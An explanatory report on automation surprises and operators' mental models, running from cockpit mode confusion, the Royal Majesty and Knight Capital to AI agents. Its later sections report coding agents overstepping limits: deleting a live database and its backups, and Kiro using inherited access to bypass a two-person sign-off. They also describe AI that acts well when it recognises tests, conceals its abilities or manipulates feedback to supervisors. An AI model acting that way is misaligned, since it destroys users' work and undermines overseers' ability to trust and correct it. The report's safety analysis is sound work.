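Sarter and Woods wanted to know how common such misunderstandings were. An earlier survey by Earl Wiener had found that about 55% of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year's experience on the aircraft were still surprised by its automation, and about 20% said it had modes or features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods put the statements from Wiener's survey to 737-300 pilots at one airline and got similar results. They also asked the pilots to describe actual incidents.

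The descriptions concerned the flight management system, the computer that can fly a programmed route. Pilots sent 28 reports of mode changes they had not commanded. The most common change occurred when the aircraft was climbing or descending too steeply to keep its speed within limits. The autopilot stopped holding the rate of climb or descent the pilot had chosen, and that rate could change dramatically.

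In other incidents the automation did nothing when pilots expected it to act. One crew had programmed the computer to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. They did not update the cruise altitude, so the aircraft flew past the point where it should have begun descending. Its speed dropped from 280 to 190 knots before the pilots worked out what was wrong. When they started the descent themselves, the computer flew the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its planned path.

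Only 135 of 887 pilots replied to the survey, and those with an experience to describe may have been more likely to reply. Pilots also could not report misunderstandings they had never noticed. The survey is therefore good evidence of the kinds of confusion that happen on ordinary flights, but not of how often they happen.

Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300. The trainees picked up the basic operations quickly, but in their last sessions they still had trouble with much the same things as the experienced pilots, including uncommanded mode changes.

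The two researchers later asked A320 pilots about surprises and how they monitored the automation, to find out whether they had the same difficulty keeping track of modes. The A320's automation was more autonomous and followed a different design philosophy, but its pilots also reported surprises. As in the 737-300 survey, the reports covered only incidents that pilots had noticed and remembered.

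### What pilots did in the simulator

An experiment can put every pilot in a situation that most rarely meet. Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots fly a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had experience on the aircraft, and six were finishing their training. An instructor acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control, while an observer recorded what the pilots did and asked questions during quiet periods.

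Just before takeoff, the researchers asked the pilots to explain how they would abandon it at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle would push the levers forward again after a pilot pulled them back, so the pilot needed to disconnect it. Sixteen pilots left out that step. Three of them realized they had left it out when asked about it directly, and two thought they might hold the levers back just in case.

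These pilots knew that their aircraft had an autothrottle, whereas the captain of Flight 751 did not know about the function that was moving his levers. Most of them still described the same incomplete override, pulling back the levers without disconnecting the system that moved them. Four gave the right answer, but one of those four said that disconnecting was standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise.

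| Task | Pilots who succeeded, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Disconnect the autothrottle when abandoning a takeoff, without prompting | 4 |
| Name both important autothrottle indications during takeoff | 5 |
| Recall the altitude at which the go-around mode becomes available | 5 |
| Name all three ways to leave the approach mode | 3 |

The approach mode guides the aircraft down to the runway, and a crew may have to leave it suddenly to avoid a collision. Fourteen pilots suggested at least one way of leaving it that would not have worked. Failing to name all three working methods is not serious in itself, because a pilot needs only one, but trying a method that doesn't work first could waste several seconds.

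In another test, the researchers removed the radio signal that guides an aircraft down at the correct angle, and the matching symbols disappeared from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at that display. The researchers concluded that removing an indication may be a poor way to show that something has failed.

Experience helped with some things but not all. Nine of the 14 experienced pilots knew what the autopilot would do if they demanded too steep a climb, while none of the six trainees did. But the experienced pilots had more trouble overall than the earlier surveys had suggested. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

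The percentages do not apply to ordinary flights. Sarter and Woods chose situations that pilots had already found confusing, and in some tests pilots had to explain something instead of acting. Pilots might do better when they can feel the levers moving, or worse when they have less time to think.

In a 1995 simulator experiment that Rosenkrans describes, researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The display showed each change in the normal way, but 11 of the 12 pilots deviated significantly from their intended path.

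### Looking at the mode display

Pilots in these experiments could have missed a mode change because they never looked at the display, or because they looked but did not understand it. A team from Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois, including Mumaw, Sarter and Christopher Wickens, used eye tracking to distinguish between these explanations.

Twenty pilots from two US airlines, half of them captains, flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator from San Francisco to Los Angeles. They all flew only that aircraft at work. An experimenter acted as the second pilot. The pilots had to reselect modes when the runway, altitude or speed changed, and when instructions took the aircraft off its programmed route. At several points the researchers displayed a false mode to see whether the pilots would notice. After the flight, they tested the pilots' mental models of the automation.

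In the most informative event, the aircraft was cruising in VNAV ALT, a real mode that would hold its altitude and prevent it from starting its programmed descent. To descend on schedule, the pilot had to change to VNAV PTH. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that only four of the 20 pilots made sure they had the right mode in time. Nine of the other 16 looked at the VNAV ALT indication but did nothing about it. Many of the pilots who missed the descent were surprised and could not explain it.

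More than half of the pilots who failed had therefore looked at the information they needed. VNAV ALT and VNAV PTH differ by three letters, and a pilot who sees "VNAV" may recognize that the computer is controlling the aircraft vertically without working out what it will do next. Others may have read the full label correctly but not known that VNAV ALT would prevent the descent. The team could not distinguish between these pilots using eye tracking, so it also tested their mental models.

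Similarly, very few of the pilots who looked at the false modes acted to correct them. This evidence is slightly weaker, because a pilot might reasonably trust an aircraft that is flying normally over a conflicting display. Throughout the flight, pilots paid much more attention to basic readings such as airspeed and altitude than to the modes. They often did not check that a mode they had selected was active, and they often missed automatic changes.

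People can also look straight at something without noticing it, and an eye tracker would still record this as monitoring. Mumaw and Billman cite an experiment in which almost half the viewers of a video failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit because they were concentrating on a task. They also point to pilots whose thoughts wander while their eyes are on the instruments.

Pilots don't always notice a mode change that is displayed to them. Boeing's research found that they missed 30 to 40% of mode changes on the main flight display, even though a green box appeared briefly around each new mode.

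### The *Royal Majesty*

Ships' officers face the same problem at a slower pace. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* was sailing from Bermuda to Boston on 10 June 1995 when it ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt. In its 1997 report, the NTSB traced the error to a mode change more than 33 hours earlier.

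Less than an hour after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. Without satellite signals, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its heading and speed. Dead reckoning does not account for wind and currents that push the ship sideways. The receiver beeped for about a second and displayed "DR" and "SOL" in small letters, but it continued to give a latitude and longitude as usual. The autopilot steered by these positions and could not detect that they no longer came from satellites.

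The officers told investigators that they knew what the letters meant but had not seen them. They checked the ship's position regularly, but took it from the same GPS receiver. Another receiver on the bridge, which used Loran-C radio signals from the shore, would have revealed the error. An alarm that compared the GPS position with the bridge system's dead reckoning did not sound, because both positions were now dead-reckoning estimates and they agreed.

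On the second evening, the chief officer expected to pass a buoy and saw one on the radar at about the right time. It was a different buoy, which marked a wreck. Later, the second officer could not find the next buoy but told the captain he had seen it, because the GPS receiver showed the ship on course. Lookouts reported unexpected lights and then blue and white water ahead, but the second officer still did not change course.

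The NTSB blamed the officers for relying too much on the automation and the second officer for failing to act on several warning signs. It also blamed poor training by the cruise line and flaws in the design of the bridge system and the procedures for using it. The officers had more than a day to discover the mode change, so they didn't miss it for lack of time. Their routine checks made them more confident in a wrong position because nearly everything they checked depended on the same receiver.

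### Why training was not enough

Many pilots did not understand the automation, so airlines had reason to hope that better training would solve the problem. But training managers told Woods and Sarter that manufacturers were building systems that took more time to learn than airlines had for training. Airlines taught some basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest in service. When an airline found a better way to train, competition encouraged it to produce equally skilled pilots sooner instead of more skilled pilots in the same time.

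Mumaw explains that learning on the job did not fill the gap because pilots had no teacher to ask and the aircraft gave them too little feedback to work out why it had behaved as it did. They could also avoid modes they did not understand. An airline pilot can fly for years using a few familiar modes and not need to understand the others until an unusual situation arises.

In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe tested what pilots had learned by the end of this process. They analysed answers from 178 airline pilots, each of whom had to explain three incidents in which the automation worked properly but did something unexpected. The captains averaged more than 9,000 hours in automated aircraft.

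| Unexpected behaviour | Pilots who gave only acceptable explanations |
|---|---|
| Overshot the radio beam leading to the runway after a sharp turn | 83% |
| Kept climbing after the pilot selected a lower altitude during levelling off | 49% |
| Did not turn immediately after takeoff | 48% |
| Did not join the approach to a new runway | 29% |
| Missed an altitude limit during a programmed descent | 21% |

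The second incident involved the same phase of flight as the Bangalore crash, when the autopilot is levelling off and responds differently to a new altitude. Only about half the pilots could explain it. Pilots were best at explaining the overshoot, which can also happen when flying by hand, and worst at explaining incidents that depended on calculations hidden inside the flight computer. Their rank, flying hours, experience with automation and source of training did not predict how well they explained the incidents.

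That last result counts against the idea that experience eventually corrects a faulty mental model. It does not show that training has no effect, since the study had no untrained pilots for comparison. Some of the incidents may also have concerned aircraft types that the pilots did not fly. But if some airlines or courses had taught this material well, their pilots should have stood out.

Operators can also know the right fact and fail to use it. Three of the pilots in the 1993 experiment understood how the autothrottle worked during takeoff but did not use that knowledge when describing how to abandon a takeoff. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge, and they recommend practising in realistic situations instead of memorizing more facts. Pilots who have practised this way still need some other means of knowing which mode is active at a given moment.

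### The case for better monitoring

Many safety specialists think that pilots need to monitor their instruments more carefully. Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes (2002), in *Enhancing Flight-crew Monitoring Skills Can Increase Flight Safety*, argued that effective monitoring by the crew can be the last line of defence against an accident. The Air Transport Association of America, which represented airlines, told pilots to scan the mode display deliberately and regularly, not only after selecting a mode, because so many modes change on their own.

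Accident records give this view some support. Mumaw and Billman cite an industry analysis of 18 accidents and incidents in which crews lost awareness of what the aircraft was doing. In every case, the crew's attention had already moved away from the flight path. On the *Royal Majesty*, a single comparison with the Loran-C receiver would have exposed the error, and it required no new equipment or deep knowledge of the GPS receiver's modes.

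There is also evidence that pilots can learn to monitor better. *Cognitive Engineering in Training* identified monitoring skills and knowledge that pilots learn from experience but not from their courses, and these are good candidates for teaching. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that Sumwalt and a colleague, Reidemar, were similarly optimistic, though Reidemar conceded that people are poor at sustained vigilance and that the brain is not well suited to watching instruments that rarely fail.

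In *Monitoring for Flight Path Management*, a NASA presentation to a pilots' union, Feary, Mumaw and Billman (2020) argue that no pilot, however hard they try, can stay completely aware of the flight path throughout a working day. Other tasks, interruptions, fatigue and wandering thoughts all interfere with monitoring. One pilot had told Woods and Sarter that changes could creep in "unless you stare at it", but a pilot who stares at the mode display is neglecting something else.

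Monitoring also depends on having a good mental model of the automation. Pilots cannot watch everything, so they look where they expect something to change. A pilot who does not expect entering a new altitude to change the mode has no particular reason to check the mode display afterward. Telling that pilot to be more disciplined might prompt an extra check, but the nine 747-400 pilots who looked at the wrong mode and did nothing needed to understand what they were seeing.

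The argument for monitoring discipline is strongest when operators would understand the display if they noticed it. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers said this was true of them. Even in their case, the discipline that mattered was comparing independent sources of information, and looking at the GPS position more often would not have helped.

Researchers also know less about how two pilots monitor together than about how one monitors alone. *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit* (Jarvis, 2017) tracked the eyes of 17 Boeing 737 crews because earlier work had mostly studied individual pilots at the controls. In the 747-400 study, the second pilot was an experimenter, so the results do not show how often a real colleague would have caught the mistake.

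### What has changed since the 1990s

Regulators and manufacturers have since given more attention to design. In 2006, the United States updated its certification standard for autopilots and related systems for the first time since 1964, in line with European regulators. In the accompanying guidance, the FAA asks manufacturers to consider known sources of mode confusion, such as identical knobs for different functions. It also recommends drawing attention to a newly active mode by boxing and flashing it for about ten seconds, and in some situations by using sound.

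Boeing had already studied green boxes around new modes, and pilots still missed many changes. A longer, flashing box may do better, but the guidance does not help a pilot who notices "VNAV ALT" and misunderstands it. Boeing therefore also explored a simpler experimental cockpit with only seven modes and labels such as "CLIMB" and "LEFT TURN" that describe what the aircraft will do. Researchers at NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins used mathematical methods to search for confusing modes before an aircraft flies.

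Better designs spread slowly because airliners stay in service for decades. Mumaw made this point in 2000, when Boeing was relying on improved training in the short term and expected new displays to take longer. Pilots still fly aircraft with the older style of mode display.

*Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024) reviewed the research for the FAA three decades after the 737-300 experiment. Official bodies had complained about inadequate monitoring in 1994, 1996 and 2013, and the NTSB had linked it to more than 80% of accidents. However, calling monitoring inadequate after an accident does not show that a reasonable crew would have done better.

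Some airlines now hope to use eye tracking in training, so that instructors can see where a pilot is looking. Sarter considers this promising but says the equipment and methods need more work. She also found that researchers do not know what effective scanning looks like for a single pilot or a whole crew, or how it should change during a flight. Most official guidance describes the awareness pilots should have but says little about how to get it.

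## When is an operator's picture of a system good enough to stop it?

The pilots in the simulator studies knew a good deal about their autopilots, but a few misconceptions still put them off course. Training can't cover every rule in a flight computer, so designers and instructors need a way to tell which omissions are harmless and which could make an override fail. One way is to write down the operator's mental model as precisely as the machine's rules and look for where they differ.

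### Running the machine and the mental model together

A state machine lists the conditions a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. A light switch has two states and one event. Around 2000, Asaf Degani, who later worked on the 737 MAX analysis with Barshi, and the control theorist Michael Heymann used state machines to describe both an automated system and its operator's understanding of it. They fed both the same events and combined the two descriptions into a composite model. Each state in the composite pairs the condition the machine is in with the condition the operator thinks it is in.

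An operator's picture of a system often differs from the system in detail, usually without consequence. The analyst therefore starts with a question that the operator must be able to answer, such as whether the aircraft will stop climbing at the selected altitude. Degani and Heymann then searched for three kinds of faulty match between the picture and the system.

An *error state* is a pair of states, m in the machine and u in the operator's model, that lead to different answers, c(m) ≠ c(u), to the question the analyst chose. In a *blocking state*, the machine can make a change that the operator's model does not contain, so the change will surprise the operator. In an *augmenting state*, the operator's model contains a change that the machine cannot make, such as the effect of a button that does nothing in the current mode. A mental model that produces none of these states is good enough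 for the analyst's question, though it may not be good enough for another.

An operator's mental model can be good even if it is much simpler than the machine. In *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999) argue that the model should leave out details the operator does not need. An omission matters only if some sequence of events makes the simpler model give a wrong answer, and a computer can search for such a sequence.

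### An altitude limit that disappeared

The example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Air traffic control cleared one crew to climb from 2,100 to 5,000 feet. The captain entered the new altitude, which armed altitude capture, a function that ends a climb at the chosen height. Shortly after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot entered a mode for levelling off smoothly and disarmed altitude capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to increase the rate of climb. This put the autopilot back into an ordinary climb, with nothing armed to end it.

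"Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said as the aircraft passed its assigned altitude. The captain intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. The function had armed and then disarmed, and the only sign was that the letters "ALT" had vanished from one window of the mode display. As with the altitude knob at Bangalore, the same input would have been harmless a few seconds earlier.

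*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) sets out a plausible mental model of this autopilot. In it, an armed capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot cancels it, and there is no levelling mode. Rushby used a model checker, a program that tries every possible sequence of events, to find cases where the mental model and the autopilot differed on whether the aircraft would stop at the selected altitude. The program found the captain's sequence in 0.24 seconds.

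Fixing the design was harder. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson and NASA's Everett Palmer had examined the same autopilot by hand and suggested keeping the capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. The program found that their version would cancel the capture if the pilot pressed the altitude-hold button, while the pilot would still think it was armed. Rushby reversed that part of the change, and the program found another problem. A pilot who pressed the capture button again during levelling would expect to cancel the capture, but the aircraft would continue to level off. Only the fourth version passed. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their change might interfere with the autopilot's other functions, and the program identified where it did.

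Rushby also tested a forgetful pilot by letting the pilot's belief about the capture flip at any moment, which produced many errors. Rushby then added a light that was on exactly when the capture was armed, and had the pilot check it before touching any control. The remaining disagreements did not matter by Rushby's standard, which required the pilot's model to be right only when the pilot acted.

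Rushby's test suits a pilot who is choosing which button to press. It is too lenient for overrides, because the danger is often that the pilot does nothing. A pilot who wrongly expects the trim to stay still has no reason to act, and so never reaches the point where the test compares the two models.

### An illustration with a hidden trim function

The imaginary trim system in the following example has a pause taken from MCAS, but the example leaves out almost everything else about the 737 MAX.

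The machine has five states. In *ready*, the stabilizer is still, but an automatic function will start if a sensor reading goes high. In *driving*, the function tilts the stabilizer to push the nose down. In *held*, the pilot is pressing the trim switch, which pauses the function and moves the stabilizer as the pilot wants. In *waiting*, the pilot has released the switch, and the function will restart after five seconds if the reading is still high. In *off*, the pilot has cut power to the electric trim.

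Nobody has told the pilot about the function, so the pilot's model has only three states: *still*, *trimming* and *off*. The comparison is about what, if anything, is moving the stabilizer.

| Event | Machine | Pilot's model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run begins | Ready | Still | Blocking state: the function can start, and the pilot's model has no such change |
| The sensor reading goes high | Driving | Still | Error state: the first disagreement about what is moving the stabilizer |
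| The pilot feels the nose drop and presses the trim switch | Held | Trimming | Agreement |
| The pilot releases the switch | Waiting | Still | Blocking state: the function can start again |
| Five seconds pass | Driving | Still | Error state |

The pilot's mental model of the system is inadequate even before anything goes wrong, because it doesn't include the possibility that the function will start. While the pilot holds the switch, the system behaves as the model predicts, but only until the pilot releases the switch.

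A light that comes on whenever the function is driving would remove both error states, if the pilot saw it and knew what it meant. It would not help during the five-second wait, because the light would be off and a pilot who had learned only that it meant "moving now" would not expect another movement.

One sentence of disclosure would deal with the wait: while the electric trim has power, the stabilizer may move nose-down by itself, the trim switch only interrupts it, and cutting the power stops it. Without knowing about the sensor or the five seconds, the pilot can then answer the more useful question of whether the stabilizer will stay where they leave it. It will if the power is off, but may not if the power is on. This model has only two states, compared with the machine's five, but no sequence of events makes it wrong.

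This result partly supports Boeing's argument that pilots need a procedure more than a description of every system. It also shows how little Boeing would have had to add to the manual. But the two-state model covers only how to stop the function, not how to recognize it in time.

An operator can also counter an agent repeatedly without understanding it well enough to stop it. Barshi and colleagues describe how the captain of Lion Air Flight 610 restored the trim after each of 21 activations but never mentioned it aloud. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who did not know whatever the captain had worked out and did not trim enough to keep the nose up.

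Barshi and colleagues also applied formal modelling to the real aircraft. The 737 has a switch under the cockpit floor that stops the trim motor when the pilot moves the control column against the direction of trim. If a faulty autopilot trims the nose down, pulling back stops the trim. The switch does nothing while MCAS is active, because MCAS has to work while the pilot is pulling back. A pilot who expects the column to stop the trim is then in what Degani and Heymann would call an augmenting state. Although the designers could predict what the column would do, a pilot who did not know which system was trimming could not tell whether pulling back would stop it.

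Barshi and colleagues believe that designers who made such a model early enough could remove the conflict, or alert pilots to it through a prominent mode indication, an alert or training. But Barshi and colleagues made their model after two crashes, when they knew where to look, so it is unclear whether Boeing's engineers would have chosen to model the same few parts.

### What the search leaves out

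No one can observe a pilot's mental model directly, so Rushby uses a generic one, taken from training material or suggested by human factors specialists. This is reasonable when the aim is to find bad designs, since a plausible model that fails will probably fail for some real pilots too. Rushby sees the method as an addition to simulator tests, which use realistic pilots but cover only a small fraction of the possible situations. The model checker covers all of them, but with a very simplified pilot.

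The search finds only the consequences of a wrong model. It does not cover pilots who have the right model but fail to recall it, or who have too much else to attend to. In the 747-400 study, it might have predicted trouble for pilots who misunderstood "VNAV ALT", but not for those who never looked at it.

Numerical values like speed and altitude can also give a system too many states to search, so analysts replace them with broad conditions such as "near the selected altitude", but this does not always work. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* examined an incident on Tarom Flight 381, in which the automatic speed protection on an Airbus surprised the crew. Model checking alone had difficulty with the case, so the researchers combined it with simulation.

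Rushby also suggested turning an instruction manual into a state machine and testing it against the real system, or running a pilot's model of one aircraft against another aircraft to find what conversion training should cover. Boeing could in principle have run a 737 pilot's existing model against a description of the MAX, but the model would have passed if that description had left out MCAS.

### Wrong models and wrong commands

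Safety engineers use a looser version of the same comparison for systems that include people and organisations. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to carry out System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards. STPA describes a system as a set of controllers that send commands to a process and receive feedback from it. A controller can be a person, a computer or a management team.

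Each controller has a *process model*, its picture of the process it controls, and bases its commands on that model. In a human operator, this is the mental model. The analyst first identifies the losses to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them, then maps the controllers, commands and feedback. Next, the analyst asks how each command could be unsafe, and finally why a controller might issue it anyway.

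*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) lists four ways control can become hazardous. A controller may fail to give a necessary command, give an unsafe one, give a command too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Two of these occurred on Flight 751, where nobody disconnected the autothrottle and the captain stopped pulling the lever too soon.

The controller can also be a computer. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives an example in which a computer's process model has a spacecraft on the ground while it is still in the air, so the computer disables the thrusters. The command would be appropriate if the spacecraft had landed, but it is dangerous in flight. Testing whether the command reached the thrusters would not reveal the problem.

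### How Knight Capital's repair spread the fault

Operators with a wrong model of a system can also make matters worse by intervening. Knight Capital, a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, had a failure on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, traced the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) to Power Peg, software that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers.

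Power Peg sent a customer's order to the market as a series of smaller orders, and a counter stopped it once the smaller orders had filled the original. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not check whether Power Peg still worked. In late July 2012, Knight began installing new code on its eight order-routing servers. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched it on. A technician did not install the code on the eighth server, and nobody checked the work.

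When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled orders correctly. On the eighth server, the reused setting started Power Peg, which no longer had a counter to stop it. In about 45 minutes, Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions and lost more than $460 million.

Senior staff almost immediately saw a large position building in one account, but that account collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the position was coming from. The monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The technology team searched for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Incoming orders then started Power Peg on those servers too.

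Undoing the latest change is a sensible response when software fails on the day the change goes live. The SEC's order does not record the team's reasoning, but rolling back fits a belief that the new code was at fault and the old version was safe. Nobody at Knight had realized that Power Peg was still on the eighth server or that it was sending the orders.

Before the market opened, one of Knight's internal systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". The SEC thought these gave Knight a chance to find the problem, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Even someone who read one might have missed the problem, because anyone who believed the program was long gone would find "disabled" reassuring.

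Knight's staff did not need to understand Power Peg to stop it. Disconnecting the order router from the market would have ended the trades whichever code was producing them. Removing code from particular servers was more selective, so it required a more detailed and accurate picture of the system. Disconnection would have interrupted legitimate orders, but the unwanted positions were growing by an average of nearly $150 million a minute. The SEC said Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, and they had none.

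Other remedies were possible, and at least one was probably better than telling the staff more. According to the SEC, a second check of the installation could have averted the failure. Knight also lacked an adequate control comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a control might have caught the problem without anyone having to diagnose it. The SEC's order gives no figure for how much of the loss followed the removal of the new code. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first case under a rule on brokers' access to markets.

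### What supervisors can get wrong about AI

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply Leveson's approach to AI systems that people might lose control of. They consider a human controller supervising a system that contains an AI, and ask how each part of the arrangement could fail. The supervisor's process model may be wrong about the AI's goals, abilities, past behaviour or awareness of its own situation, or about changes made by an update.

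Some of these mistakes resemble those in aviation. A supervisor who underestimates an AI may rely on safeguards designed for a weaker system, and one who overestimates it may leave it with a job it cannot do. A supervisor's picture of the system can also be right at first and become outdated as the system changes. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits to find such problems and procedures to keep changes from introducing new ones.

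Operators can also misjudge an AI in ways that have no counterpart in a trim system. Barrett and colleagues describe an AI that might behave well during tests because it recognizes them, conceal some of its abilities, or manipulate the feedback its supervisor receives. Operators usually correct a poor mental model by observing the machine for longer, but observing a deceptive AI could make the supervisor more confident in the wrong model.

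Even a supervisor who understands a system correctly may not stop it. Barrett and colleagues give the example of an organisation that knows it should take an AI offline but has come to depend on it. An AI may also act too fast for a person to respond to each step. The supervisor would then have to intervene based on a prediction of what the AI will do, which requires a better understanding of the system than reacting does.

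Barrett and colleagues demonstrated the framework on one hypothetical case, an intelligence agency's AI that monitors chats for bomb threats, and found it straightforward to apply. They also cite Simon Mylius, who used STPA on a scenario involving an AI coding agent and found that it could identify causes that less structured methods may miss. These examples support using the framework as a list of prompts, but they don't show how often supervisors make these mistakes. Barrett and colleagues did not compare their framework with others or cover systems with several interacting AI agents, and they regard its use for much more advanced AI as an open question.

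### Modelling the permissions around an agent

Rushby could search the autopilot exhaustively because a few modes and rules captured the behaviour that mattered. The next step of an agent built on a language model depends on instructions, files, web pages and earlier messages. No short list of modes determines what it will do, so an analyst cannot write the complete state machine that the search requires. Labels such as "planning" and "working" would not help much, because two agents that are both "working" may be doing very different things.

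The software around the language model is easier to describe. Suppose an agent can draft emails but needs the user's approval to send each one. The user can also select "always allow", which removes that requirement for the rest of the session. A user who selects it in the morning and forgets by the afternoon will expect a request for approval that never comes. A model checker could find this error state without a description of how the agent writes emails. A visible sign that "always allow" is on would serve the same purpose as Rushby's light.

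To know whether the agent can send an email without asking, the user needs a model with only two states, allowed and not allowed. That model stays correct however unpredictable the agent is, provided that the software enforces the permission. Software for coding agents has not always done so.

*Who Analyses the Analyser? (2026)* applies STPA to this surrounding machinery in a tool that uses a language model to help with hazard analysis. The controllers include the language model, the checks on its output, the gate through which reports leave the tool, and the engineer on call. The analysis identified hazards such as a call to the language model that the tool never logs, a report emailed with unresolved errors, and two results wrongly attributed to different versions of the model. An unlogged call would leave the engineer unaware that the agent had acted, and a wrong version number could mislead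 them about which system they were supervising. The researchers derived 29 rules and tied each to a point in the code that enforces it. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents (2026)* also draws on the STPA handbook, along with work on access control and on enforcing rules while agents run.

A model of permissions describes what an agent is allowed to do, and it is more useful when those permissions are narrow. If an agent may only read one folder, the operator can rule out most kinds of damage without predicting what the agent will do. If it may run any command on a computer with full access to the operator's accounts, an equally accurate model rules out very little. Even narrow permissions leave room for mistakes. An agent that is allowed to send an email can send the wrong one, and the operator has to look at the email to catch the mistake.

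## How do AI agents act unseen, and what happens when people try to stop them?

Narrow permissions make an agent easier to predict, but only if the operator knows the agent exists and what permissions it has. With AI agents, people often know neither. An office can get a new AI agent through a software update or a colleague's experiment, whereas an airline gets a new automatic function only when it buys or modifies an aircraft.

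Much of the evidence concerns coding agents, which use a language model to edit files, run commands and publish code for a developer. Their users report problems in public and often attach logs, so researchers can reconstruct these failures in more detail than failures of other agents, such as those in a finance department.

### How an agent escapes notice

Suppliers can switch on an agent's abilities by default. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced such a change to the company's coding agent on several subscription plans. In auto mode, the user no longer approves actions one by one. Instead, a program called a classifier sorts them into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A user who missed the announcement might still expect to be asked. But many users would have noticed little difference, because 62% had already bypassed permission requests or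 told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system).

*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) describes a small case in which an unrequested feature did some harm. A coding tool gave its language model the user's sign-in email address, which ended up in ten commits (saved versions of the user's code). The user had not known that the tool could do this.

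Scheduled jobs run when nobody is watching. One developer set OpenAI's Codex to run a task every hour and stop after 17 runs, then counted 116 runs in the logs. At one run an hour, the task would have continued for almost five days instead of finishing within one. Another developer found more than 95 commands in a project's history that discarded unsaved changes, spaced exactly ten minutes apart over 36 hours. In *Claude Code's git reset --hard Problem Is Bigger Than a Bug*, a post on a software vendor's blog, Pico (2026) blamed the product itself. But the regular spacing would also fit a recurring task that the developer had set up and forgotten, which would be just as hard to stop as one the developer never knew about.

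Agents can also start other agents. In *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported asking one agent to reorganize a program. It started several subagents, which worked on the same files at the same time and overwrote each other's edits. The attempted recovery then wiped out earlier work that the user had never committed. This is one person's account, but it illustrates how an operator following one agent's work may not know how many others are changing the same files.

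Most agents work through a person's account or credentials and inherit whatever access comes with them. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, did not know that its credential for managing web domains also allowed the holder to delete its live database. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a coding agent used the credential to delete the database and all its backups in about nine seconds. The company's founder was monitoring the agent at the time but could not stop it, according to ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026).

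### The Kiro outage

Inherited access was also at issue in a December 2025 outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. Amazon and the press disagree about how much Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was to blame.

The press account comes from the Financial Times, which spoke to four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary, engineers allowed Kiro to make some changes, and the agent decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* quotes one source saying the engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention". Wang and colleagues add that Kiro had inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the two-person sign-off that AWS normally required.

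Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization before taking any action unless users configure it otherwise, and that the engineer had been using a role "with broader permissions than expected". (A role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on.)

| | Press account | Amazon's account |
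|---|---|---|
| Scale | A 13-hour interruption to a customer-facing system | A brief interruption to one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions |
| Cause | Engineers let Kiro act without intervening | A misconfigured role, which could cause the same problem with any tool or a manual action |
| Other cases | At least one more recent outage involving an AI tool | The claim of a second event is "entirely false" |

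Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment. But an unnoticed permission is more dangerous when an agent that chooses its own method has it, because the agent may try to fix a bug by deleting everything around it. That would not occur to an engineer, who can hold excessive permissions for years without using them. By Amazon's account, the people responsible misjudged how much access the role gave, so they also misjudged the agent's authority.

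Amazon did not say in its rebuttal whether anyone approved the deletion. If Kiro asked for approval and an engineer agreed, the action was visible but the engineer's review failed to prevent it. If the engineer had configured Kiro not to ask, nobody had a chance to object.

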